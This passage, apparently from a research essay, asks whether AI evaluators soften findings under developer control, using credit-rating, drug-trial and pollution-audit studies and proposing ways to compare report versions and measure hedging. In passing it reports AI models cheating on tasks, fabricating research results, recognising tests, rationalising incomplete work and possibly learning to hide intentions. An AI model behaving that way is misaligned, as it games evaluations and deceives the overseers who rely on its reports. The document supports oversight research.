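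An accuracy ratio can't detect uniform inflation, though. If Moody's had rated every company one notch too high, the order would have stayed the same and so would the ratio. The result therefore suggests that Moody's was worse at telling risky companies from safe ones, perhaps because it favoured some over others. With only two firms in the comparison, the result could also mean that Rapid Ratings had a better method.

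### How S&P responded to Egan-Jones

Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, avoided some of this problem by comparing S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. According to the CFA Institute's 2014 digest of the study, the data covered July 1999 to the end of 2011 and included about 12,000 observations of 588 companies.

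To measure the quality of S&P's ratings, Xia estimated each company's probability of default with a standard financial model and checked how closely the ratings followed it. The ratings became three times more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones arrived. He also examined how share or bond investors reacted over the three days around each S&P announcement. Investors reacted more negatively to downgrades than before, which suggests that downgrades contained more new information, while the reaction to upgrades was not statistically significant.

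S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. If it had been copying a competitor with useful information, it should have moved its ratings up as well as down. Xia attributes the improvement to S&P's concern for its reputation, which a stricter public rating from another agency could damage. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when, and it may have picked them just as their credit risk was becoming more newsworthy. Xia used three further tests to support a causal reading, including the one-sided response, but Egan-Jones's coverage was not randomly assigned.

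More competition does not always improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn had earlier found that when Fitch, another issuer-paid agency, gained market share, the ratings of S&P and Moody's became less informative and more favourable to issuers. Fitch competed for the same clients, so a strict incumbent risked losing them. If the same holds for AI evaluation, adding evaluators that need a developer's permission could make reports milder.

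Companies may also have responded to Egan-Jones. Li (2025) found that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began covering their company, especially where the issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings. Managers presumably gained less by withholding bad news once a stricter rater covered the company.

### Where the gap is largest

If payment biases ratings, the bias should be greatest where an agency has the most to gain. Strobl and Xia (2012) tested this by comparing S&P's ratings with those of Egan-Jones. S&P was significantly more likely to give a company the higher of the two ratings if the company had more short-term debt, if it had a new chief executive or finance chief, or if S&P had rated a smaller share of its past bonds. The paper's abstract appears on Egan-Jones' *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies* page, where the company collects research, much of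 it favorable to its own ratings.

These are plausible signs of a client that a rating agency would want to please. A company with a lot of short-term debt soon needs to borrow again, a new executive may reconsider which agencies to use, and a company that has mostly used other agencies has more business to offer. None of them obviously makes a company safer in a way that S&P would notice and Egan-Jones would miss.

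Badoer and colleagues found a similar pattern seven years later. S&P was more likely to rate an issuer higher than Egan-Jones did if the issuer contributed more to S&P's revenue or was near the investment-grade line. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower defaulted more often than those on which the agencies agreed, while those that Egan-Jones rated higher did not default at a significantly different rate.

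When two honest, competent raters differ at random, the truth tends to lie between their ratings, so the Egan-Jones rating would normally add information whether it was higher or lower than S&P's. It added information only when it was lower, which is what one would expect if S&P held back some of the bad news about its clients. But Egan-Jones's higher ratings might also have added no information because they were unreliable.

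Badoer and colleagues also studied an outside change in S&P's incentives. When brokerage firms merge or close, some companies lose the analysts who publish forecasts about them, which makes an inflated rating harder to spot. S&P became more likely to rate those companies higher than Egan-Jones did, compared with similar companies that kept their analysts. One of the researchers, Christopher James, had worked as a paid expert for S&P in lawsuits about ratings, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

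Researchers disagree about whether investors allow for inflated ratings. Strobl and Xia found no sign that bond prices reflected the factors that widened the gap, but Badoer and colleagues found that investors demanded higher yields when S&P was more positive than Egan-Jones. Herpfer and Maturana think it depends on the investor. Banks that made the original loans charged more where the agencies' conflicts were greater, but the funds that later bought the loans did so to a lesser extent.

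### Objections to using investor-paid raters as the benchmark

An investor-paid agency also has clients to please. A client that is long (owns a company's bonds) benefits from a high rating, while one that is short (has bet that their price will fall) benefits from a low one. In 2013, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sanctioned Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, for falsely stating that it did not know its clients' positions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports that, at least three times, somebody told Sean Egan, the agency's founder and primary analyst, whether a client was long or short.

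*Investor-Paid Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2020), the paper behind that post, reports an experiment testing whether such knowledge matters. Participants tended to bias ratings towards a client's position, but less when they expected sophisticated investors to scrutinise the result. The experiment can't establish that Egan-Jones did the same, but it does mean that a gap between the two kinds of agency's ratings could reflect bias in either one.

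The two kinds of agency also see different evidence. Issuer-paid agencies argue that access to companies' private information helps them rate accurately (Lee, 2021). Chin compares S&P, which has that access, with Egan-Jones, which relies on public information. If S&P's ratings are more generous, the difference may therefore reflect what it learned in private.

Ratings also serve different users, and Zhao cites an argument by Beaver and colleagues that agencies tailor their ratings to those users' needs. Investors looking for trading advice want good and bad news promptly. Regulators and lenders write ratings into rules and contracts, so a sudden downgrade that the agency soon reverses can force an institution to sell bonds needlessly. On this view, slower ratings from an officially recognised agency may reflect caution.

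An abstract on the Egan-Jones page describes a test by Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2011) of whether official certification explains the differences between investor-paid and issuer-paid ratings. In 2007 the SEC recognised an investor-paid agency, giving it the same certification as the issuer-paid agency in the comparison, so any differences due to certification should have shrunk. The investor-paid ratings were more timely, and responded more evenly to good and bad news, both before and after 2007. This is good evidence that certification was not the main cause, although the agency may have kept the customers and habits it had before recognition.

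*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019), the published version of the study by Milidonis, reports that investor-paid agencies' lead over issuer-paid ones in changing ratings weakened after 2002, when regulators began reforming the industry. From then on, each group's rating changes helped to predict the other's.

### Recent tests with mixed results

Herpfer and Maturana's study comes closest to testing for softening itself, because it follows the same agency and borrower while the cost of a downgrade changes. On Disney's loan, for example, S&P could cut the rating one notch from A+ without affecting Disney's interest bill, but a one-notch cut from A would raise it. Comparing the two situations within one loan removes fixed differences between borrowers and between agencies, and doesn't require a second rater.

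An agency was 26% less likely to downgrade a company in a given quarter when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. This was a drop of 0.67 percentage points from an average of about 2.6%. The effect was stronger where the agency's rating determined the interest rate, particularly for potentially more profitable clients.

A company with more at stake might hide bad news better, leaving the agency with nothing to withhold. Herpfer and Maturana therefore looked at companies hit by a steep fall in commodity prices, which everyone could see, and found the same reluctance to downgrade. They also found no sign that companies facing costlier downgrades had borrowed less to avoid them or later performed better. Each of these results could have another explanation, but it is hard to think of one that fits them all.

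S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitments to impartial ratings. Herpfer and Maturana found no evidence that the agencies became less reluctant to downgrade afterwards, and this reluctance was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. That is not very surprising, since the incentives remained. It is also a reason to be cautious about pledges of editorial independence in AI evaluation that leave the developer free to refuse access next time.

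Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, were less favourable to investor payment. They compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model made ratings stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and at best about as accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but was also more likely to reverse them, so some of the extra updates were false alarms.

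Klement's blog post about the study, *Are issuer paid ratings really better*, describes how the study compared correct warnings with false alarms. A rater can catch more defaults by calling more companies risky, so the fair test is how many it catches for a given number of false alarms. S&P did better than Egan-Jones over both one and three years.

These results weaken any general claim that a rater is more trustworthy because the rated company doesn't pay it. But they are compatible with Herpfer and Maturana's results. S&P could be stricter than Egan-Jones on average, because of better information or a stricter house style, and still go easy on a client when a downgrade would be expensive. Similarly, an AI evaluator with a tough reputation could soften the few findings that matter most to its partners.

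The newest dispute concerns private ratings, which agencies show only to the issuer and selected investors. Insurers have to hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so when they invest, they may want a generous rating as much as the issuer does. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* describes a study of 109 securities that moved to private ratings in 2023, done by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US insurance regulators. The private ratings were on average 2.74 notches higher than the regulators' own assessments. The gap was 3.01 notches for smaller agencies and 1.9 for larger ones.

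The association later withdrew the report. KBRA, a rating agency with an obvious interest in the matter, objects that the sample was a tiny part of the 8,152 privately rated securities that insurers held. The sample could also exaggerate the typical gap, since insurers have most reason to seek a private rating when they expect a better result. But in June 2026 The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reported on new research that found private-credit ratings systematically understate risk.

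More broadly, rating errors seem to follow revenue. Research summarized in the Review of Finance found that agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to the types of debt that earned them the most. In 2005, agencies earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (securities built from pools of mortgages and other loans) as from corporate bonds. By 2009, they earned more from corporate bonds.

### Which conditions hold for AI evaluators

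Overall, the research makes a good case that payment from issuers has inflated some ratings, while leaving the typical size uncertain. Economists could measure effects of a fifth of a category, or seven downgrades in a thousand, because of four conditions that AI evaluators mostly do not meet:

- A common scale exists only in part. METR's time horizon places different models on one scale of hours, but cheating made the estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. The judgments that would be easiest to soften, such as whether a developer's evidence is adequate, have no shared scale.
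- There are not hundreds of cases. METR's list has fifteen evaluations, against the 588 companies in Xia's study. Even if every evaluator published as much as METR, an effect as small as the one Herpfer and Maturana found would be invisible for many years.
- A dated change in who pays has not yet provided a usable test, but one could. If a government began paying one developer's evaluators on a known date, researchers could compare their reports with those of evaluators whose funding stayed the same. METR takes no fees from developers, so it would need a change in who controls its access. The employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October 2026 is a poor substitute, because it also changed what METR could see, which is the difficulty Bonsall raised about the 1970s.
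- A clear later outcome is mostly missing. A default is a public event with a date, whereas a model can cause no disaster even if an evaluator badly understated the danger. If the true chance of a serious incident were 4% per model and evaluators said 2%, the most likely result for fifteen models would be no incident either way, with a probability of 54% at the higher risk and 74% at the lower one.

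## Comparing a public report with a fuller record of the same work

Statistical tests like those on credit ratings need hundreds of reports, but an outsider can compare versions of a single report. The best comparison would be between the public report and the fuller private report that the evaluator gives only to the developer. Each difference would be a specific passage that somebody removed or reworded. Because both versions would have the same author and evidence, most of the innocent reasons for two testers to disagree, such as different models, tasks, skills or house styles, would not apply.

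The comparison can't show why a passage changed. A missing paragraph might have contained a trade secret, a mistake or an embarrassing result, and the developer might have insisted on removing it. But an outsider could at least ask the evaluator about a particular passage instead of asking whether it softens or withholds findings in general.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

The method has a well-known precedent in medicine. A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must register the relevant trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), specify in advance how it will analyse them, and submit the results and raw data. The FDA therefore has a record of each trial even if no journal publishes it.

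Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the two records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They matched trials to journal articles using details such as drug, dose, sample size, duration and lead investigator. If they found no article, they contacted the company, eventually by certified letter, before counting the trial as unpublished. Few articles named a main outcome, so the researchers used the first comparison between drug and placebo that each article reported.

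| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's judgment | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, while the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. The drugs' average effect was also about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, at 0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31. Each drug still beat placebo when all its trials were counted, so the published results overstated a real effect.

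The 22 unpublished trials without a positive result resemble withheld findings, and the 11 with a conflicting article resemble softened ones. Nine of those 11 articles left out the disappointing result on the planned main outcome, and two gave more prominence to a better result. But Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had never submitted the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles covering several trials, so they probably counted some published trials as unpublished.

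Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer drugs. By their count, the share of negative trials with an article that agreed with the FDA had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' efficacy had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. New rules from 2005 and 2007 on registering trials and reporting results may explain some of the improvement, although the newer sample is small.

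### Pollution audits in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to establishing a motive, because the researchers changed the auditors' incentives at random. Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay an auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the two-year study of 473 plants, which the researchers conducted with the regulator.

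About half the plants came under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants still under the old rules.

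Under the old rules, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant. They put 73% of plants in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, an auditor's reading was 28.8 percentage points more likely than an engineer's to show compliance. The new rules cut this gap by 23.4 points, or about four-fifths:

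0.288 − 0.234 = 0.054

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so differences in skill or house style between auditors can't explain the result. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of random assignment or re-measurement because they introduced all the changes together. This limits the lesson for AI, where the main concern is access rather than payment.

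The Gujarat study compared reports with new measurements rather than with a private version. Plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to collect the samples, so auditors had probably not taken some of the readings and had no honest private record of them.

Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who found that one credit rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team, and that the difference between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

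### METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

METR's private reports to developers are not available for this kind of comparison. The closest substitute is a pair of public documents, the two versions of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One reviews the report Anthropic shared on 11 February, and the other reviews the 3 March revision. METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response. METR submitted both versions for publication review on 4 March, when Anthropic could still veto publication entirely. METR said it aimed to remove this right from future agreements.

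An appendix explains the main differences. The March version drops two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that private correspondence had already resolved, which leaves 15 of the 23 open issues. METR graded 15 of Anthropic's claims in both versions. Its grades changed only for the claim that a model trained by Anthropic's current methods is relatively unlikely to have dangerous and consistent goals of its own. In February METR mostly agreed with this claim but found significant issues with the reasoning. In March it agreed with the claim and found the reasoning sufficient. METR's overall conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible, did not change.

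A side-by-side reading also shows smaller edits that the appendix doesn't list. In February METR wrote that the changes in scale and training since Opus 4.5 "are significant enough" that the older model's behaviour offered no strong reassurance about the new one. In March it changed this to "are plausibly significant enough" and dropped a request that Anthropic support its more optimistic view with experiments. But METR also removed a hedge in that passage by no longer calling its own time-horizon results "very uncertain".

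The added "plausibly" is the kind of edit this method should catch, but its cause is unclear. Anthropic may have given METR a better argument, although the passage that METR quotes from Anthropic's report is the same in both versions. METR may also have reconsidered. Or the edit may have come from publication review, because METR says it rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about the changes in scale and training, and this appears to be that issue. But both versions went through the same review, so a redaction would probably have affected both.

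The larger changes are easier to explain. Anthropic had revised its report, so the evidence had changed, and many of the dropped issues probably reflect improvements that METR had requested. Confirming this would require both versions of Anthropic's report, including the redacted passages, which Anthropic said it would share only with its own technical staff and some external reviewers. As with its two May reviews, METR recommends that readers use the original version.

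Readers have less to compare for the previous year's review because METR did not publish the earlier version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discloses in a footnote that the earlier version had 17 minor and six significant issues, compared with nine minor and three significant issues in the published one. METR had also added some issues between the two versions, so more than 11 of the original issues must be missing from the published review.

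Some of that change was clearly an improvement. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

### System cards beside evaluators' own texts

When a developer's system card covers the same work as an evaluator's own report, a reader can compare those too. This mainly checks the developer's account. If the card is milder, the developer may have played down the finding. Even a close match can't rule out that the evaluator had already softened the finding in its own report.

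METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* credits OpenAI with describing the cheating and other misbehaviour in the card. According to R&D World, the card acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". This wording is milder than METR's finding because it doesn't compare the model's cheating with that of other models, but harsher because it mentions fabricated research, which METR's post does not. A fair comparison would have to cover the whole card, since a finding softened in one sentence may be reported fully elsewhere.

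The two documents also make different claims about the model's abilities. OpenAI states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches its High threshold for AI self-improvement. METR concluded only that Sol did not meet the Critical threshold, the level above High, and it relied partly on benchmark scores OpenAI supplied. A model could reach High without reaching Critical, so METR's conclusion does not confirm OpenAI's, though a hurried reader could easily think it does.

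METR itself found a clearer mismatch between two of Anthropic's documents. The sabotage report on Opus 4.6 stated that 0 of 16 surveyed staff believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's system card stated that three of them had originally called this likely and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR wrote that the sabotage report somewhat overstated the result and that the follow-up might have put pressure on those staff. Both documents were public, so any careful reader could have found the mismatch by comparing them.

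### A procedure for coding the differences

Without fixed rules, a suspicious reader will notice the deletions that look bad and overlook the rest. A more reliable procedure would have five steps:

1. List every claim in each version, with its numbers, its stated certainty and its place in the report.
2. Match the claims across versions by model, test and subject, much as Turner and colleagues matched trials with articles.
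3. Remove titles, dates and redaction marks, and label the versions A and B at random, so that the coders don't know which is public.
4. Have two coders independently record whether each claim is the same in both versions, stronger in one, more prominent in one, or absent from one.
5. Reveal which version is public, code each claim from the fuller version as kept, weakened, moved or missing, and note any reason the evaluator gave.

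*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used similar coding on reports about o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rated each as meeting the criteria of the STREAM reporting standard fully, partially or not at all. Comparing two versions of a report would require finer judgments, because a coder would have to decide whether a changed adverb matters.

METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report provide an example of each code.

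| Point in the February review | March review | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests may have missed other misaligned behaviour | Same wording | Kept |
| Changes since Opus 4.5 "are significant enough" to prevent strong reassurance | "are plausibly significant enough" | Weakened |
| The model often rationalises incomplete work (raised as an issue and listed in an appendix) | No longer an open issue, but still in the appendix's list of misaligned behaviour | Moved |
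| Dangerous goals could also arise outside reinforcement learning | Only in the appendix's list of removed issues | Missing from the assessment |

Coders should also record claims that are stronger in the public version, since private information is not always worse news. For example, Anthropic published a high score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether it could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

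Recording both directions also allows a simple statistical test. Suppose 12 claims differ in strength and 10 of them are weaker in the public version. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 10 out of 12 being weaker would be:

(66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

The numerator counts the ways to get 10, 11 or 12 weaker claims, and the denominator counts all possible outcomes. Such a result would suggest a real tilt towards weaker claims if the changes were independent, but often they won't be, because a single decision can alter several sentences. Even a real tilt doesn't prove softening, since a developer's factual corrections tend to favour its own model. The coders may also guess which version is public if it is much shorter.

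### Who could obtain a private report

Turner and colleagues could make their comparison because a regulator held the fuller record. The FDA had put its reviews of the four newer drugs online, and for the eight older ones the team used copies that colleagues had obtained under the US Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers federal agencies' records, so it could apply to a report by the government's own AI testers or to one that a developer had filed with an agency. It doesn't cover METR's or OpenAI's own files, and it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has similar limits, but it applies to AISI, which is part of a government department.

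Regulators may have stronger powers. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the law. Such a request could cover a relevant private report from an outside evaluator. But the Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, so officials might be able to compare the private report with the public one but not publish what they found.

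In American civil lawsuits, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let each side demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from third parties, including evaluators. A nondisclosure agreement generally doesn't defeat a subpoena. But someone must first bring a case in which the report matters, and a judge can issue a protective order to keep the documents confidential.

Committees of the US Congress can also subpoena documents. House of Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but have little practical means of punishing a refusal. When Anthropic declined to give the Commons business committee the unredacted text of METR's November 2026 assessment, the committee had only written to the company and had not formally ordered it to produce the text.

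### When the private version is softened too

An evaluator writes its private report for the developer whose cooperation it needs, so it may soften that version too. Suppose an evaluator confirms that a model cheated in 16 of 100 tasks, but writes "a few" in both the private and the public report. Coders comparing the two would mark the claim as kept, and the evaluator would wrongly appear candid.

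Detecting a softened or withheld finding would require earlier records, such as drafts, internal messages and test transcripts. The FDA's reviewers had the raw data and the original plan for each trial, and the engineers in Gujarat took new measurements. A regulator could similarly count instances of cheating in an evaluator's transcripts, or rerun the tests if the developer still had the same version of the model. Even these checks would miss a test the evaluator had decided not to run.

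In 2025, Anthropic answered METR's checklist of assumptions about Opus 4. METR made a small attempt to check those answers, which remain private, for misrepresentations. It asked to interview Anthropic employees who had not seen the answers. It had done only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Legal access could also change what evaluators write. An evaluator that expects a court or regulator to read its private report has a reason to write it more cautiously too, or to share the worst findings on a call instead. Some of the evidence for METR's 2025 review came from calls with Anthropic's staff, and comparing documents would not reveal what was said on a call if nobody took notes.

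## Measuring hedging and certainty, and how they shift after disputes

An outsider who cannot obtain the private report can still study the wording of the public one. An evaluator that wants to avoid giving offence might weaken its claims with hedges such as "may" or "we cannot rule out". If its reports became markedly more tentative just after a dispute over access, that would be reason to suspect softening. But evaluators also have honest reasons to be tentative, and these have grown since 2025.

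### Counting words from a list

The simplest way to measure hedging is to search a text for words on a list of hedging terms. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, a study of how clinicians edit the notes that AI software drafts from conversations with patients. They merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers labelled every term and, by majority vote, classed 386 as making a statement less certain ("likely", "maybe"), 46 as making it more certain ("definitely") and 104 as doing neither.

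The reviewers' agreement was 0.72 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final list, two reviewers would agree on 56% of terms by chance. A kappa of 0.72 would then imply that they agreed on about 88%. This is good agreement, but the reviewers judged words in isolation. The program also ignored capital letters, so in an evaluator's report it would count the month of May as a hedge.

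There is no standard list of words for measuring hedging and certainty. The 2025 paper *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, a study of discussions between language models, used only 70 hedging expressions and 65 expressions of certainty. Lists made for one field also transfer badly to another. The clinical list includes "if" and "or", and swapping one for the other was among the most common edits that Zhou and colleagues recorded. In a report on an AI model, "if" will often just describe the conditions of a test.

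Researchers often convert the counts into a hedged-sentence rate, the share of sentences with at least one hedge. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in 48 reports from online tools that tell companies their duties under the EU's AI Act. Using 213 hedging cues, they found an average rate of 65%, compared with 13% to 23% in standard research collections of hedged text. The tools generate their reports from questionnaire answers, so the 65% gives a sense of scale but is not a benchmark for human evaluators.

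Eight tools assessed the same six scenarios, and their average hedging rates ranged from 34% to 92%. A large gap between two evaluators could therefore reflect house style. The rate is also unstable in short texts. One tool's reports averaged 3.3 sentences, so hedging one more sentence would raise the rate by about 30 percentage points. Tao and colleagues call the rate a screening measure and note that some hedging is appropriate, because a company's legal duties can depend on facts the tool doesn't have.

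### Classifiers and language models as judges

A sentence classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as certain or uncertain, so it can take context into account. Farkas and colleagues (2010) describe a well-known comparison of classifiers, a competition run that year by CoNLL, a conference on language processing. The best system for biomedical papers caught about 88% of the uncertain sentences, and about 85% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain. The best system for Wikipedia articles caught only about 52% of the uncertain sentences, and about 72% of the sentences it flagged were uncertain.

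Newer classifiers probably do better, but an outsider would still have to test one on evaluators' reports before trusting it. At the Wikipedia system's error rates, a real rise of ten percentage points in uncertain sentences would appear as a rise of less than five.

A language model can also judge how strongly a text makes a claim. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to rate the main claims of journal articles from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong). This method can catch a weak paraphrase even if it contains no words or phrases from a list of hedges. But Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human readers' ratings, because the study was about how language models would interpret the articles. The method's error rate as a substitute for a human judge is therefore unknown.

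*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, found that they handle words for probability consistently but don't match them well to actual probabilities. This is a reason for some caution about using a model as a judge, but consistency matters more when comparing reports over time. If a model judge always scores one point too high, the error is the same before and after a dispute, so it cancels. It won't cancel if the judge scores too high on some subjects and too low on others, and the later reports cover different subjects. An outsider could check for this by having two people score a sample of the claims the model scored, without knowing the date or the developer.

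The strength of a claim can also depend on where it appears in the document. In six of the eight journals Thelwall studied, the model rated the main claim as weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. METR publishes some evaluations as brief summaries and others as long reports, so someone comparing a summary with the body of a report could mistake a difference in format for a change in candour.

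### Spin

A report can also mislead without any hedges. Medical researchers call one form of this "spin". *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010) defines spin as reporting that, whatever the motive, presents a treatment as beneficial although the trial found no statistically significant difference on its main outcome, or distracts readers from that result. For example, an article might emphasise a subgroup of patients who did better. Of 72 reports of such trials, 58% had spin in the abstract's conclusions and 18% had it in the title.

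The definition of spin leaves out motive, so a coder can identify spin by comparing an abstract with the trial's results. For the same reason, finding spin doesn't establish softening.

An AI evaluator would do the equivalent by emphasising something reassuring when the main finding is bad. Transformer complained that METR used "a solid chunk" of its brief GPT-5.6 Sol summary to reassure readers about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour. A strict coder might record that as spin, while a more lenient one would note that METR also stated the cheating plainly.

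Counting hedge words can miss doubts that a writer leaves out. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The statement contains no hedges, so a hedge count would rate it as very clear. According to Brinsa, however, the company privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public statement therefore matched the company's best guess but left out its doubt.

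Some of METR's harshest sentences contain hedging words. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A list of hedges that includes "think" would count this sentence. In November 2026 METR wrote that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, which is also hedged but was more critical than Anthropic's own position. A coder therefore needs to separate adverse claims from reassuring ones, because a hedge makes an adverse claim milder but a reassuring claim more worrying.

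Changes in hedging can also offset each other. Between its two reviews of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) added "plausibly" to the passage on scale and training and removed "very uncertain". The net change in hedges is about zero, even though METR changed the certainty of two separate statements.

### Honest reasons for more hedging

The evidence itself became less certain as models became too capable for the tests to measure well. In November 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that interval is 4.7 times the bottom, and METR called the model a low-risk incremental improvement. For GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, the top was almost 900 times the bottom. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that one way of counting the model's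 cheating gave a result beyond the range where METR trusts the test.

A hedge count would probably show METR becoming more timid about OpenAI between these reports. The weaker measurement can explain that difference. METR needed OpenAI's approval for both reports, so a new approval requirement can't explain it.

Evaluators also have to be more cautious because models increasingly recognise tests. Transformer reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model might have recognised fewer tests, or recognised them without mentioning it. Unless Apollo could tell which, it would be right to hedge any conclusion about how the model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

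*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes short deadlines, which can have the same effect. An evaluator's hedges would then result from the developer's control over access, not from a decision to soften the findings.

METR gave further reasons for careful wording in its August 2025 notes on scientific communication. It tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper, though short versions have no room for many caveats. Many readers of its original paper on time horizons thought the results applied to all tasks, but METR was confident only about software tasks that a program can score. METR wished it had made such limits clearer in places like the blog post, and this experience led to many of the caveats on the main graph of its next major study.

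In January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a post for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of the measurements. An evaluator that responds to such mistakes will add caveats over time, whatever its relations with developers. The general trend can also be toward less hedging. Thelwall cites a study of 2,652 articles in the journal *Science* that found hedging declined between 1997 and 2021.

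### Certainty relative to the evidence

Thelwall draws on a distinction from linguistics that solves part of this problem. Linguistic certainty is how strongly an author states a claim, while epistemic certainty is how well the evidence supports it. Softening lowers the first and leaves the second unchanged. An outsider should therefore score each claim by the gap:

gap = certainty of the wording − certainty that the evidence supports

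An adverse claim with a negative gap is worded less strongly than its evidence supports. If the evidence is poor and the evaluator admits it, both scores are low and the gap is near zero. Each claim has to be scored separately because a single report can contain both strong and weak evidence. For example, METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol was very tentative about the time horizon but direct about how much cheating METR had detected.

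METR's main estimate in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a useful example because both its wording and much of the public evidence are numerical. METR said a rate of around two times was "likely". The table compares the range that METR said would not surprise it with the benchmark results in Bot Mutiny's account. Dividing the top of each range by the bottom shows how uncertain it is.

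| Source of the range | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the main benchmark analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.9 |
| METR's wording | 1.3 to 3 | 2.3 |
| Estimates under different analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 2.6 |

METR's stated uncertainty is wider than the statistical interval, as it should be, since the interval doesn't cover doubts about the choice of analysis. The stated uncertainty is slightly narrower than the range of results from different choices of analysis. The gap for this claim is therefore close to zero on the public evidence. Most lists would count "likely" as a hedge, but it is a fair description here.

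A softened version might have said that progress "may have increased somewhat". That would have understated the evidence, because even the lowest estimate in the table is above 1 and the main estimate is close to 2.

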